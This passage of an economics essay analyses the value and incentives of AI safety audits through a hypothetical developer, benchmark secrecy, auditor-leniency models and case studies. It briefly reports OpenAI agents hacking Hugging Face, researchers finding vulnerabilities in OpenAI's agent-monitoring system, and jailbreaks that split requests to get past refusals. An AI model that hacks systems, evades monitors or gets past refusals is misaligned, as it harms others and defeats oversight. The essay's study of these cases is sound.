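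Secrecy keeps *z* low but does not reduce *c*. As models improve, even unseen questions become too easy, and replacements cost more because fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang still call a benchmark non-rival once it becomes a public standard. One person can read the questions without preventing others from reading them, but in Esposito and Zhang's own model exposure uses the questions up. That makes a published test more like a common-pool resource, such as a fish stock, than a public good.

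An auditor that keeps its questions secret asks readers to trust it. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the owner of a private test alone decides who may take it, when to change it and how to score the answers. Outsiders can't check the test for wrong answers or for a choice of topics that favours one developer. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because Larch can see any questions that the auditor sends through Larch's servers.

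Wohnig and colleagues want sealed tests, with a fixed share of the questions retired and published for inspection every round, and are promoting their own platform for this, PeerBench. Esposito and Zhang would also keep live questions secret, but they would publish the procedures, including who writes the questions, how the test's owner checks for leaks and when it retires old material. Their model assumes that publishing questions makes a test decay faster and that publishing procedures improves its renewal, so it sets out the case for this compromise but does not test it.

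A test can mislead even if it never leaks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation also includes an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the press. Each developer's model has six abilities, including coding, knowledge and safety. Thirteen tests score the models, each weighting the six abilities differently, and developers can't see the weights. Language models make the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules do in others.

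The researchers compared each published score with how well the model served the customers whose needs best matched that test. In the runs with language models, moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap between score and service on ten tests and widened it on three. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine. The gap widened, for example, on the clinical reasoning test, which gives credit mainly for knowledge. Its private version shifted some of the credit to general reasoning, where the developers were stronger, so scores rose without any improvement in service to customers.

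That shift of credit was an assumption. Dave and colleagues represent privacy mainly by changing each test's weights, as a stand-in for leaks, memorisation and training to the test, and the stable pattern disappeared when they left the weights unchanged. In the fixed-rule runs, 93 to 96% of the effect came from scoring the same abilities differently, and very little came from changes in what developers built. Four of the thirteen results also reverse when only the customers who care most about safety are counted. The simulation doesn't cover how much auditing anyone buys, and they offer it only as a source of hypotheses. The practical hypothesis for auditors is that secret questions may measure something slightly different from what the test is publicly described as measuring.

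### How much auditing would be enough

In 1954, Paul Samuelson set out the condition for the right amount of a public good. With a private good such as bread, each buyer stops when another loaf is worth no more to them than it costs. But everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good at once, so society should keep adding units until the sum of everyone's benefits from one more unit equals the cost of that unit.

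Suppose Larch has four rivals and publishes what its auditor finds. If Larch buys *e* weeks of auditing, the audit costs *e*²/2 in units of $100,000, so its marginal cost is *e*. Each extra week costs more than the last because the auditor must bring in rarer specialists and interrupt more of Larch's staff.

Each week is worth 2 to Larch and 14 to the public. It is worth 4 to Larch's rivals combined, but 1 of that is profit they take from Larch by making the same repairs and winning some of its customers.

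Larch subtracts the 1 it loses to rivals from its own gain of 2, so it buys only one week. If the five developers decided together, they would count 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, because profit that moves between them doesn't benefit the group, and they would buy five weeks. Adding the public's 14 brings the total to 19, so Samuelson's condition gives nineteen weeks.

| Who decides | Gain counted per week | Weeks | Cost of the audit | Net gain to everyone |
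|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch alone | $100,000 | 1 | $50,000 | $1.85 million |
| All five developers | $500,000 | 5 | $1.25 million | $8.25 million |
| Everyone affected | $1.9 million | 19 | $18.05 million | $18.05 million |

A subsidy of 18, or $1.8 million, per week would close the gap, since Larch would then count 1 + 18 = 19. But the government would pay $34.2 million for an audit that costs $18.05 million, because the early weeks cost less than the late ones but earn the same subsidy. A contract for exactly nineteen weeks would need to pay Larch only $16.2 million, though the government would have to know Larch's costs to set that price. Both arrangements also pay for weeks in which the auditor learns nothing.

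The example leaves out the shortage of auditors. The field has only a few hundred people, so spending a nineteenth week on Larch keeps auditors from auditing some other developer. Counting that loss would put the optimum below nineteen weeks until more people had trained.

Esposito and Zhang describe the same shortfall with a parameter α, the fraction of a test's social value that its producer captures. In the example, α is 1/19 (about 5%) for Larch alone and 5/19 (about 26%) for the five developers together. They list the real value of α as an open question. The public's gain of 14 is just as uncertain, and if it were zero, the developers could reach the optimum of five weeks by themselves. The case for a subsidy therefore depends mostly on how much an audit reduces harm to people outside the industry.

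### When other developers' findings replace or improve your own

So far in the example, Larch buys one week of auditing whatever its rivals do. Now suppose that all five developers are alike and publish their findings. Once the rivals' findings make Larch's own auditing less valuable, Larch starts to free ride, doing less auditing because it can use what the others supply.

That happens if findings are substitutes, as when five auditors look for the same way past the same kind of safeguard. Suppose each week of auditing that a rival buys lowers the value of Larch's next week by one eighth of a unit. Each developer then chooses *e* = 1 − 4*e*/8, so *e* is two thirds of a week. Findings can also be complements, as when a rival's published method helps Larch's auditor find flaws it would have missed. If each rival week raises the value of Larch's next week by the same amount, each developer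 chooses *e* = 1 + 4*e*/8, so *e* is two weeks.

A government subsidy that paid for nineteen weeks of auditing at Larch alone would lead the four rivals to stop their own auditing if findings were substitutes. If findings were complements, each rival would instead increase its auditing from two weeks to 5.4.

Economists studied both cases for computer security in the early 2000s, when the US government was urging companies to tell each other about break-ins. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) treats security knowledge mostly as a substitute. In one of its examples, two firms spend 10 and 8 on security when they share nothing. If the bigger spender shares a quarter of what it learns and the other shares half, the paper's formulas give spending of about 6.9 and 6.3, and each firm is exactly as secure as before.

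The best spending for the two firms together would be about 6.4 and 8.4. Free riding therefore makes the total of 13.1 too low, but even the ideal total of 14.9 is well below the original 18. A drop in audit spending after developers start to share findings would not prove free riding, because some of the drop would come from avoiding duplicate work. Expected losses from break-ins plus spending come to 29 without sharing, 24.1 with sharing and 23.7 with sharing and ideal spending, so nearly all of the gain in this example comes from sharing itself.

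The firms in the model won't share security information unless something makes them. The more one firm tells the other, the less the other spends on security and the less it has to share in return. Sharing more therefore raises a firm's own costs, even though the model leaves out the risk of embarrassment or of exposing trade secrets. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified one of the industry centres set up to share such information.

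The proposed remedy is to charge each member firm for the other members' losses, minus the losses they would expect if everyone shared and spent ideally. Each firm would then care about the others' losses as much as its own, and the payments would average out to zero. But someone has to know what losses to expect, which is difficult for a kind of AI disaster that has never happened.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share with each other, then compete on price. Sharing is risky because news of a break-in may leak and drive customers away, but customers have more confidence in a firm when they know a competitor is helping it prevent break-ins. If this confidence raises demand enough, more sharing or spending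 by one firm leads the other to do more of both.

Stronger competition increases sharing and spending in this model, because greater customer confidence lets the firms avoid deep price cuts. If cooperation reduced demand instead, the firms would share nothing. The result can also reverse when shared knowledge lowers the cost of each sale, since a rival with lower costs can undercut the firm that helped it. Even in the favourable case, firms acting separately share and spend less than the level that would maximise their joint profit, which is itself below the social optimum. These three levels rank in the same order as the one, five and nineteen weeks for Larch.

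Neither model was built for AI, but AI audits probably include cases that fit each. Once one auditor has published a flaw that five AI models share, the auditors of the other four have no reason to look for it, as in Gordon and colleagues' model. An audit programme that made hospitals more willing to buy AI from any supplier would be closer to Gal-Or and Ghose's model.

### How much of the value is really public

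A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still say the 14 is too high, because most of an audit's value goes to people who can pay for it. Much testing does look like that. Esposito and Zhang describe companies that have staff review an AI system's output in daily use, and note that one company's results don't easily carry over to another. If a hospital group checks whether Larch 3 reads the group's patient notes correctly, a bank learns almost nothing from the answer, and the hospital group has every reason to pay for the check itself.

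The five developers could also treat a shared flaw as a club good, keeping the finding among themselves and splitting the bill, which would need no public money. In the example, this takes Larch from one week to five. Because the early weeks are the cheapest, those five weeks deliver 46% of the net gain that nineteen would.

But the club can exclude only other developers, and it cannot charge the public for the safety people gain when Larch repairs its model. Keeping the finding secret can also reduce the public's gain, because a sixth developer may go on selling a model with the same flaw.

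A government with enough at stake might pay on its own. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some states may be what Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", meaning actors that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. Britain's spending of £66 million a year on its AI Security Institute fits this description, since repairs that follow the institute's tests also protect people in other countries. A state that counts only the benefit to its own residents will still stop early. If its residents receive 5 of the public's 14, the most it would offer Larch is 5 per week, which would buy six weeks.

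The sceptic's best argument is that the public includes customers, who may already pay for their share of the benefit. Suppose 10 of the 14 goes to Larch's own customers and they pay Larch the full amount through higher prices. Larch alone would then buy eleven weeks and the club would buy fifteen. The club would achieve 96% of the possible net gain, so a subsidy would add very little.

Customers could well pay for audits of everyday reliability themselves, but they have less reason to pay for an audit of whether the AI model Larch 3 could help someone make a virus, because most of the people at risk aren't customers. A government that subsidised both kinds of audit at the same rate would spend much of its money on tests that customers would have paid for anyway.

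## What an audit finding is worth to rivals and the public

The weekly gains in Larch's example were assumptions. Estimating them for a real audit requires working out what people would do differently if they had the auditor's finding. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected result of choosing with it minus the expected result of choosing without it. By this measure, even an alarming finding is worth nothing if it changes nobody's choice.

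### From a flaw to a sum of money

Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers can get past Larch 3's refusals by splitting up their requests. If the flaw exists, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting it. Repairing it saves Larch $50 million, after the cost of the repair. Each of Larch's four rivals has an even chance of having the same flaw and would also save $50 million by repairing it. If every affected developer makes the repair, the public avoids $500 million of harm. Before the audit starts, the finding is worth

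- to Larch: 0.10 × 0.80 × $50 million = $4 million
- to the rivals: 0.10 × 0.80 × 4 × 0.50 × $50 million = $8 million
- to the public: 0.10 × 0.80 × $500 million = $40 million

The total is $52 million, of which Larch receives about 8%, or about $4 million. If the audit cost Larch $5 million in fees, delay and exposure, Larch would turn it down, even though its total value to everyone would be about ten times that cost.

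All these sums depend on what happens after the auditor reports. The table shows three other outcomes. In the second row, a third of the public's gain depends on Larch's own repair. In the last row, the auditor publishes before anyone makes the repair, and attackers use the details to do $700 million of harm.

| What follows the finding ($ million, expected) | Larch | Four rivals | Public | Total |
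|---|---|---|---|---|
| All affected developers repair | 4 | 8 | 40 | 52 |
| Only Larch hears of it and repairs | 4 | 0 | 13.3 | 17.3 |
| Nobody repairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All repair, but attackers strike first | 4 | 8 | −16 | −4 |

Keeping the finding secret destroys two thirds of its value but costs Larch nothing. Publishing it early can be worse than not doing an audit. Software security researchers usually deal with both problems by telling the affected companies in confidence and publishing after a fixed period. That would preserve the $52 million here, provided nobody leaks the finding and the companies use the time to make repairs.

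The $4 million estimate also depends on Larch doing nothing without an audit. Suppose instead that Larch could make the repair as a precaution, that the repair costs $3 million, and that the $50 million is the saving before that cost. Repairing without an audit would gain Larch 10% of $50 million, less the $3 million cost, or $2 million. With an audit, Larch would repair only if the auditor found the flaw, which is worth 8% of $47 million, or $3.76 million. The audit then adds only $1.76 million.

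In this case, the audit could harm the public. After a clean result, the chance that Larch 3 has the flaw is about 2.2%, so it makes sense for Larch to skip the repair. But repairing the model without an audit would have fixed the flaws that the auditor misses. If Larch keeps the results to itself, the public is $3.3 million worse off than if Larch had skipped the audit and made the repair.

### Gains and losses for rivals

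A published finding can give other developers a free repair, but it can also affect them in other ways, some of them harmful.

| Effect of publication | Larch | Rivals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals repair the same flaw | Little change | Gain | Gain |
| Customers leave Larch for rivals | Loss | Gain | Little change, or a gain if the rivals' models are safer |
| Customers distrust every AI developer | Loss | Loss | Gain if the distrust is deserved, loss if it isn't |
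| Rivals learn how Larch builds its models | Loss | Gain | Gain or loss, depending on what faster development brings |

Suppose news of the flaw moves $30 million of profit from Larch to its rivals. With an 8% chance of this happening, Larch's expected gain falls from $4 million to $1.6 million, and the rivals' expected gain rises from $8 million to $10.4 million. The total expected gain stays at $52 million, but Larch is less willing to be audited.

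Now suppose the news also makes customers wary of AI in general, which costs each rival $40 million. The rivals' expected position drops by $12.8 million, to a loss of $2.4 million. They would then prefer that nobody publish an audit of Larch, even though half of them probably have the flaw themselves. Whether developers would support public auditing therefore depends a good deal on how much distrust a finding creates across the industry, and other industries have better data on this than AI does.

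### What Volkswagen's fraud did to BMW

Volkswagen fitted its American diesel cars with software that detected a laboratory emissions test and limited pollution only during the test. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust on the road instead. Press accounts put the grant at $50,000 to $70,000. The nonprofit expected to show that diesels could meet America's strict limits. The researchers tested three cars. A BMW mostly met the limits, but two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators then spent more than a year testing cars and questioning the company before making the fraud public in September 2015, so the grant was only part of the cost of exposing it.

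*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) used two methods to measure how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected other German carmakers. The first, difference-in-differences, compared how those firms' performance changed after the scandal with how non-German carmakers' performance changed, which cancels out anything that affected the whole car market. The second, a model of demand, expressed the brands' lost appeal in dollars. Buyers valued the other German firms' vehicles at an average of $2,057 less after the scandal, and the spillover cut those firms' annual sales by 34.6%.

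An earlier version of the study by Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost American sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion, though the published version supersedes these totals. The main cause was damage to the reputation that German carmakers shared, and buyers' retreat from diesel added to the losses. The three brands also gained customers from Volkswagen, but far fewer than they lost to distrust.

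BMW suffered even though its car had done well in the road tests that started the affair. Distrust of Mercedes-Benz had more basis, since its owner, Daimler, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that its diesels had evaded emissions rules. The $5.2 billion is lost revenue, not a loss to society, because many of the lost buyers presumably bought a car from another company.

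Writing on the business school website INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers advised companies that share a reputation to prepare for damage to it, especially if they have shared it for a long time. AI developers have shared theirs for only a few years, which might limit the damage. But few customers can distinguish between AI developers as well as car buyers can distinguish between Volkswagen and BMW, which might make the damage worse.

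In 2007, manufacturers recalled millions of toys in the United States, many because of lead. In a 2012 paper, Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman compared that year's Christmas sales with those of earlier years, by type of toy and by manufacturer. They found that sales of infant and preschool toys fell even for manufacturers without recalls, so distrust outweighed whatever business these manufacturers took from the firms that had recalls. A firm that recalled one type of toy did not lose disproportionately on its other types. Parents seem to have blamed the kind of toy more than the company. If buyers of AI reason in the same way, a bad audit of one developer's coding agent could hurt sales of every coding agent but not of the same developer's translation service.

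Both studies concern scandals that filled the news for months. An audit that finds a flaw the developer has already fixed is much milder news, so these numbers are probably close to an upper limit on its effect.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Later that month, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, including which questions to answer, what access they would need and how to share the findings. Its own investigation followed on 26 August and covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation as a partnership, so OpenAI took part.

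Everyone already knew something had gone wrong in this case, whereas the auditor in Larch's example looks for a flaw that probably isn't there. The investigation could be valuable only by changing what people did next. OpenAI could contain its agents better. Other developers, who run similar agents, could check whether theirs would behave the same way. Hugging Face and similar companies, which count as part of the public here, could learn what to defend against. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, took the findings beyond OpenAI in written testimony to the US Senate on the incident and on patterns across the industry.

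Bad publicity was also less of a worry than usual. Customers already knew about the attack, so most of the damage to trust came before METR published anything, and explaining the cause could even limit the distrust to the practices responsible. Larch, which is deciding about an audit before a launch, risks creating bad news where there was none. This is one reason to expect developers to accept outside investigators more readily after an accident than before a release. Publishing could still help attackers, because a step-by-step account of a successful break-in is useful to them as well as to engineers who want to prevent the next one.

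The work continued in October, when METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The value of these findings to OpenAI's rivals depends on how many of them had similar gaps and closed them, and companies have little reason to announce that.

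### METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic

Rivals can repair a flaw that an audit reveals, but they might use the findings of METR's next large investigation to develop AI faster. The investigation examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous abilities.

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report from the outside, and judged in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. For the new assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held some fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing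 power, headcount and AI use. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, not counting the time of Anthropic's staff.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The central measurement came from an index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

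METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees rated themselves up to 12 times as productive with the newest model. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

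Outsiders could not have produced this estimate. Much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Access also exposed a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated 1.97 on one indicator from figures in the private version, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

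A difference that small can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" line. An honest figure of 1.97 is worth far more than one that readers will take to mean "safely below two" if crossing that line obliges Anthropic to take further precautions, but little more if nothing follows from crossing it.

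### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact it and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers that its conclusions relied on the missing material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than it thought ideal.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

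In the terms of the table above, McCandlish was claiming that disclosing the know-how in the report would benefit rivals and harm the public. The argument is sound if faster development is dangerous, and the racing models give some reason to think it is. But withholding the know-how also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers can't tell from the redactions which motive decided them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had more reason than usual to be careful about what investors and competitors read.

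The two reasons no longer coincide when the reader is not a competitor. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, again because the material could accelerate other developers. White conceded that outsiders would find METR's work hard to verify and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

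Byrne (2026) replied by letter that day. He accepted the case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity doesn't prevent a company from showing a document to a parliamentary committee. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's narrower request answers most of McCandlish's argument. A committee doesn't train AI models, so it can't use the roadmap, but it could use the evidence to judge whether Britain needs new rules. The remaining objection is that each additional reader makes a leak more likely. That is a reason to limit the number of readers and control how they see the document, but it seems a weaker reason to exclude every elected body.

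Other critics differed over how much the public had lost. Brinsa complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, wanted fewer redactions but thought the report worth having even with them, and he urged Congress to subpoena the full text. He also pointed out that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning limits on computing power, data or ideas that might slow progress. METR had seen no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though its view changed several times during the assessment. The removal of this analysis may be the most consequential loss, because a legislator deciding how urgently to act needs to know whether the acceleration will continue, and a rival deciding where to invest would want the same information.

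METR can work inside a company and still publish its findings without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, states that nothing important to its conclusions was withheld beyond what the report notes. The subject probably explains much of the contrast. Whether agents could escape a company's control is awkward to discuss, but the answer doesn't teach a competitor how to train a better model, while an investigation of research speed consists largely of information that would.

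### The numbers nobody has

Some inputs to Larch's example could be measured for real audits. Developers could plant known flaws in a test model and count how many an auditor finds, which would replace the assumed 80%. An auditor could try each successful attack on the other developers' models, with their permission, to replace the assumption that half of them share a flaw.

Customers' reactions are harder to measure. The Volkswagen study worked because a sudden shock hit a market with good sales data for each brand. AI developers sell much of their output through private contracts, and audit results often appear on the same day as a new model, so researchers can't tell which of the two moved sales. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, researchers could compare its share price with the market on the day an audit comes out. That could still mislead, because news that Anthropic is improving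 its models twice as fast might please its investors for the same reason it alarms a safety regulator.

The least certain figure is how much harm a repair prevents to the public. Larch captures 25% of the finding's value if the public saves $50 million instead of $500 million, but only 1% if it saves $5 billion. Insurers and courts may eventually provide data on losses from everyday errors, though not from catastrophes.

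People disagree even about whether sharing know-how does more good than harm. Estimating the value of the pages that Anthropic removed would require knowing how much they would speed up a rival, and whether the world would be better or worse off as a result. A government that expected mostly benefits from faster AI would want the pages published. A government that feared an AI race would want to keep them from other developers, but it would have at least as much reason to read them itself.

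## How choosing and paying the auditor changes the findings

All these estimates assume that the auditor reports what it finds. Under a developer-pays arrangement, the audited developer chooses and pays its auditor, as in most industries. An auditor that wants Larch to hire it again therefore has a reason to report less, and one that reports honestly may lose money.

### The reward for leniency

Suppose the auditor finds that Larch 3 fails one of the tests in Larch's own safety policy. It can report the failure, or soften the wording until Larch seems to have passed. Softening it keeps a client worth $15 million in future profit. There is also a 10% chance that someone later exposes the false report, which would cost the auditor $50 million in damages and lost business. Leniency pays if

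profit from keeping the client > chance of exposure × penalty

The right-hand side is $5 million, so leniency leaves the auditor $10 million better off. The two sides are equal when the chance of exposure is 30%.

The $15 million depends on how much more likely Larch is to rehire a lenient auditor than an honest one. Suppose Larch's future contracts are worth $25 million to the auditor, and Larch would rehire a lenient auditor 90% of the time and an honest one 30% of the time. Leniency then raises the chance of being rehired by 60 percentage points, which is worth $15 million. If Larch rehired both equally often, leniency would earn the auditor nothing.

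Random assignment has the same effect. If a regulator picks Larch's auditor at random every year, a harsh report doesn't change the auditor's chance of getting the job again. Larch could still offer a bribe, perhaps disguised as a consulting contract, but it would have to offer more than the auditor expects to lose from being caught.

| Arrangement | Reward for leniency | Expected penalty | What pays |
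|---|---|---|---|
| Larch chooses, 10% chance of exposure | $15 million | $5 million | Leniency |
| Larch chooses, 30% chance | $15 million | $15 million | Neither |
| Random assignment, 10% chance | 0 | $5 million | Honesty |
| Random assignment, $8 million bribe, 10% chance | $8 million | $5 million | Leniency |
| Random assignment, $8 million bribe, 20% chance | $8 million | $10 million | Honesty |

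An auditor chosen by lot can still be lazy. If the auditor can save $1 million of testing by copying Larch's own results, with only a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty of $500,000 won't deter it. Random assignment therefore works best when someone also checks the auditor's work.

For the worst risks, the chance that an auditor's error is exposed could plausibly be as low as 1%. If an auditor wrongly says that a model can't help anyone make a virus, it may take years for an attack to prove it wrong, and there may never be one. If Larch chooses the auditor and the chance of exposure is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion to make leniency unprofitable, but an audit firm worth $50 million can't lose that much.

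### An experiment with polluting factories

The best test of these ideas comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court order there has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

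Nobody trusted the audit results. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and interviewees said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. Taking the required samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits, most of them textile factories. They put 233 plants into the new system at random and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

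- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced second visits, called backchecks, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

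Late in the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% of plants at between 75 and 100% of the limit. In the backchecks, 59% of plants were over the limit.

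| Measure late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and backchecks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

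The first row shows a fall of about 80% in false reports. It compares two groups of plants at the same time, because the researchers had no backchecks from before the experiment. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on better firms joining the new system.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system.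 Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this part had an effect of its own, although the comparison over time wasn't randomised. Higher fees alone probably didn't make auditors honest. The new system paid about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but doing the work properly cost an estimated 26,000 more than inventing the readings, so an average auditor would have earned more by taking the higher fee and inventing them.

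### What could transfer to AI audits

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, for example through a fund that several developers pay into. Random assignment would be harder because AI auditors specialize. The 42 audit firms in the first year of the Gujarat experiment could all take the same kinds of sample, but a team that tests for biological risk can't replace one that looks for deception in a model's internal workings. If three qualified biology teams existed and Larch could safely give any of them access, choosing among them by lottery would still remove much of the reward for leniency.

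Backchecks would only partly carry over to AI. Two teams can measure the same factory chimney with the same instrument, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves outside that test's setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more when evaluators test groups of interacting agents instead of single models.

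A second team could still check the factual parts of an audit. It could rerun the two hundred virology questions on a stored copy of Larch 3, compare the scores, and look in the logs to see whether the first team ran all the tests it reported. This would catch invented data, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

Having a second team repeat the audit would be much less useful for checking a judgment such as "Larch 3 can't reliably help an attacker". If the second team gets a dangerous answer that the first team didn't, the first team may have been lenient, or the second may have been better at attacking models. Planting known flaws in a test model would avoid this problem, but an auditor could find every planted flaw and still fail to report a real one, especially if it can guess which flaws were planted.

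Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky where accuracy can't be measured directly. If auditors earned more for agreeing with a second team, each would have a reason to report what it expected the other to report, and an auditor with an unusual but correct finding would earn less. Paying per flaw would encourage auditors to pad their reports with trivial flaws. Paying for accuracy makes more sense when auditors are searching for deliberately planted flaws or running tests with exact scores.

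The Gujarat regulator also had power over factories. In the year before the study, it penalized about 10% of the plants by having their water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest reports reduced pollution because factories expected the regulator to act on them. An honest report on an AI model would do less if neither a regulator nor customers responded to it.

### How bond issuers shopped for ratings

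Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into bonds needed credit ratings to sell the bonds, because many investors could buy only highly rated ones. A bank could show a planned bond to several rating agencies, hear what rating each would probably give, and hire the most generous. An agency the bank rejected earned little or nothing for its work.

Rating shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest, and the same problem can arise with safety audits. Suppose a developer privately hires three auditors, each with a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, and publishes only the most favourable report. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

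Credit rating agencies may also have changed their ratings to win business. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest this. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that one agency's monitoring team, which followed bonds after they were sold, judged complex mortgage-related securities more accurately than its commercially minded ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by bond issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

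A clearer comparison comes from corporate bond ratings, which Moody's began charging issuers for in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's also charged them, its ratings rose to match, mainly for bonds likely to bring in larger fees or with weaker credit.

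In 2013, Griffin, Tang and Jordan Nickerson found that complex mortgage-related securities with top ratings from both big agencies defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one. If shopping were the whole problem, the securities with two top ratings should have been safer, since the missing rating on the others might have been a bad one. The researchers also found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This looks more like agencies matching each other's leniency to keep clients than like shopping alone.

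Payment wasn't the only cause of the bad ratings. The agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could have made too.

In 2008, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that they would charge upfront for their ratings. An agency could then earn a fee even if the bank disliked its opinion, but banks still chose whom to hire. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in finance or elsewhere, that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

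### Who pays the evaluators of AI

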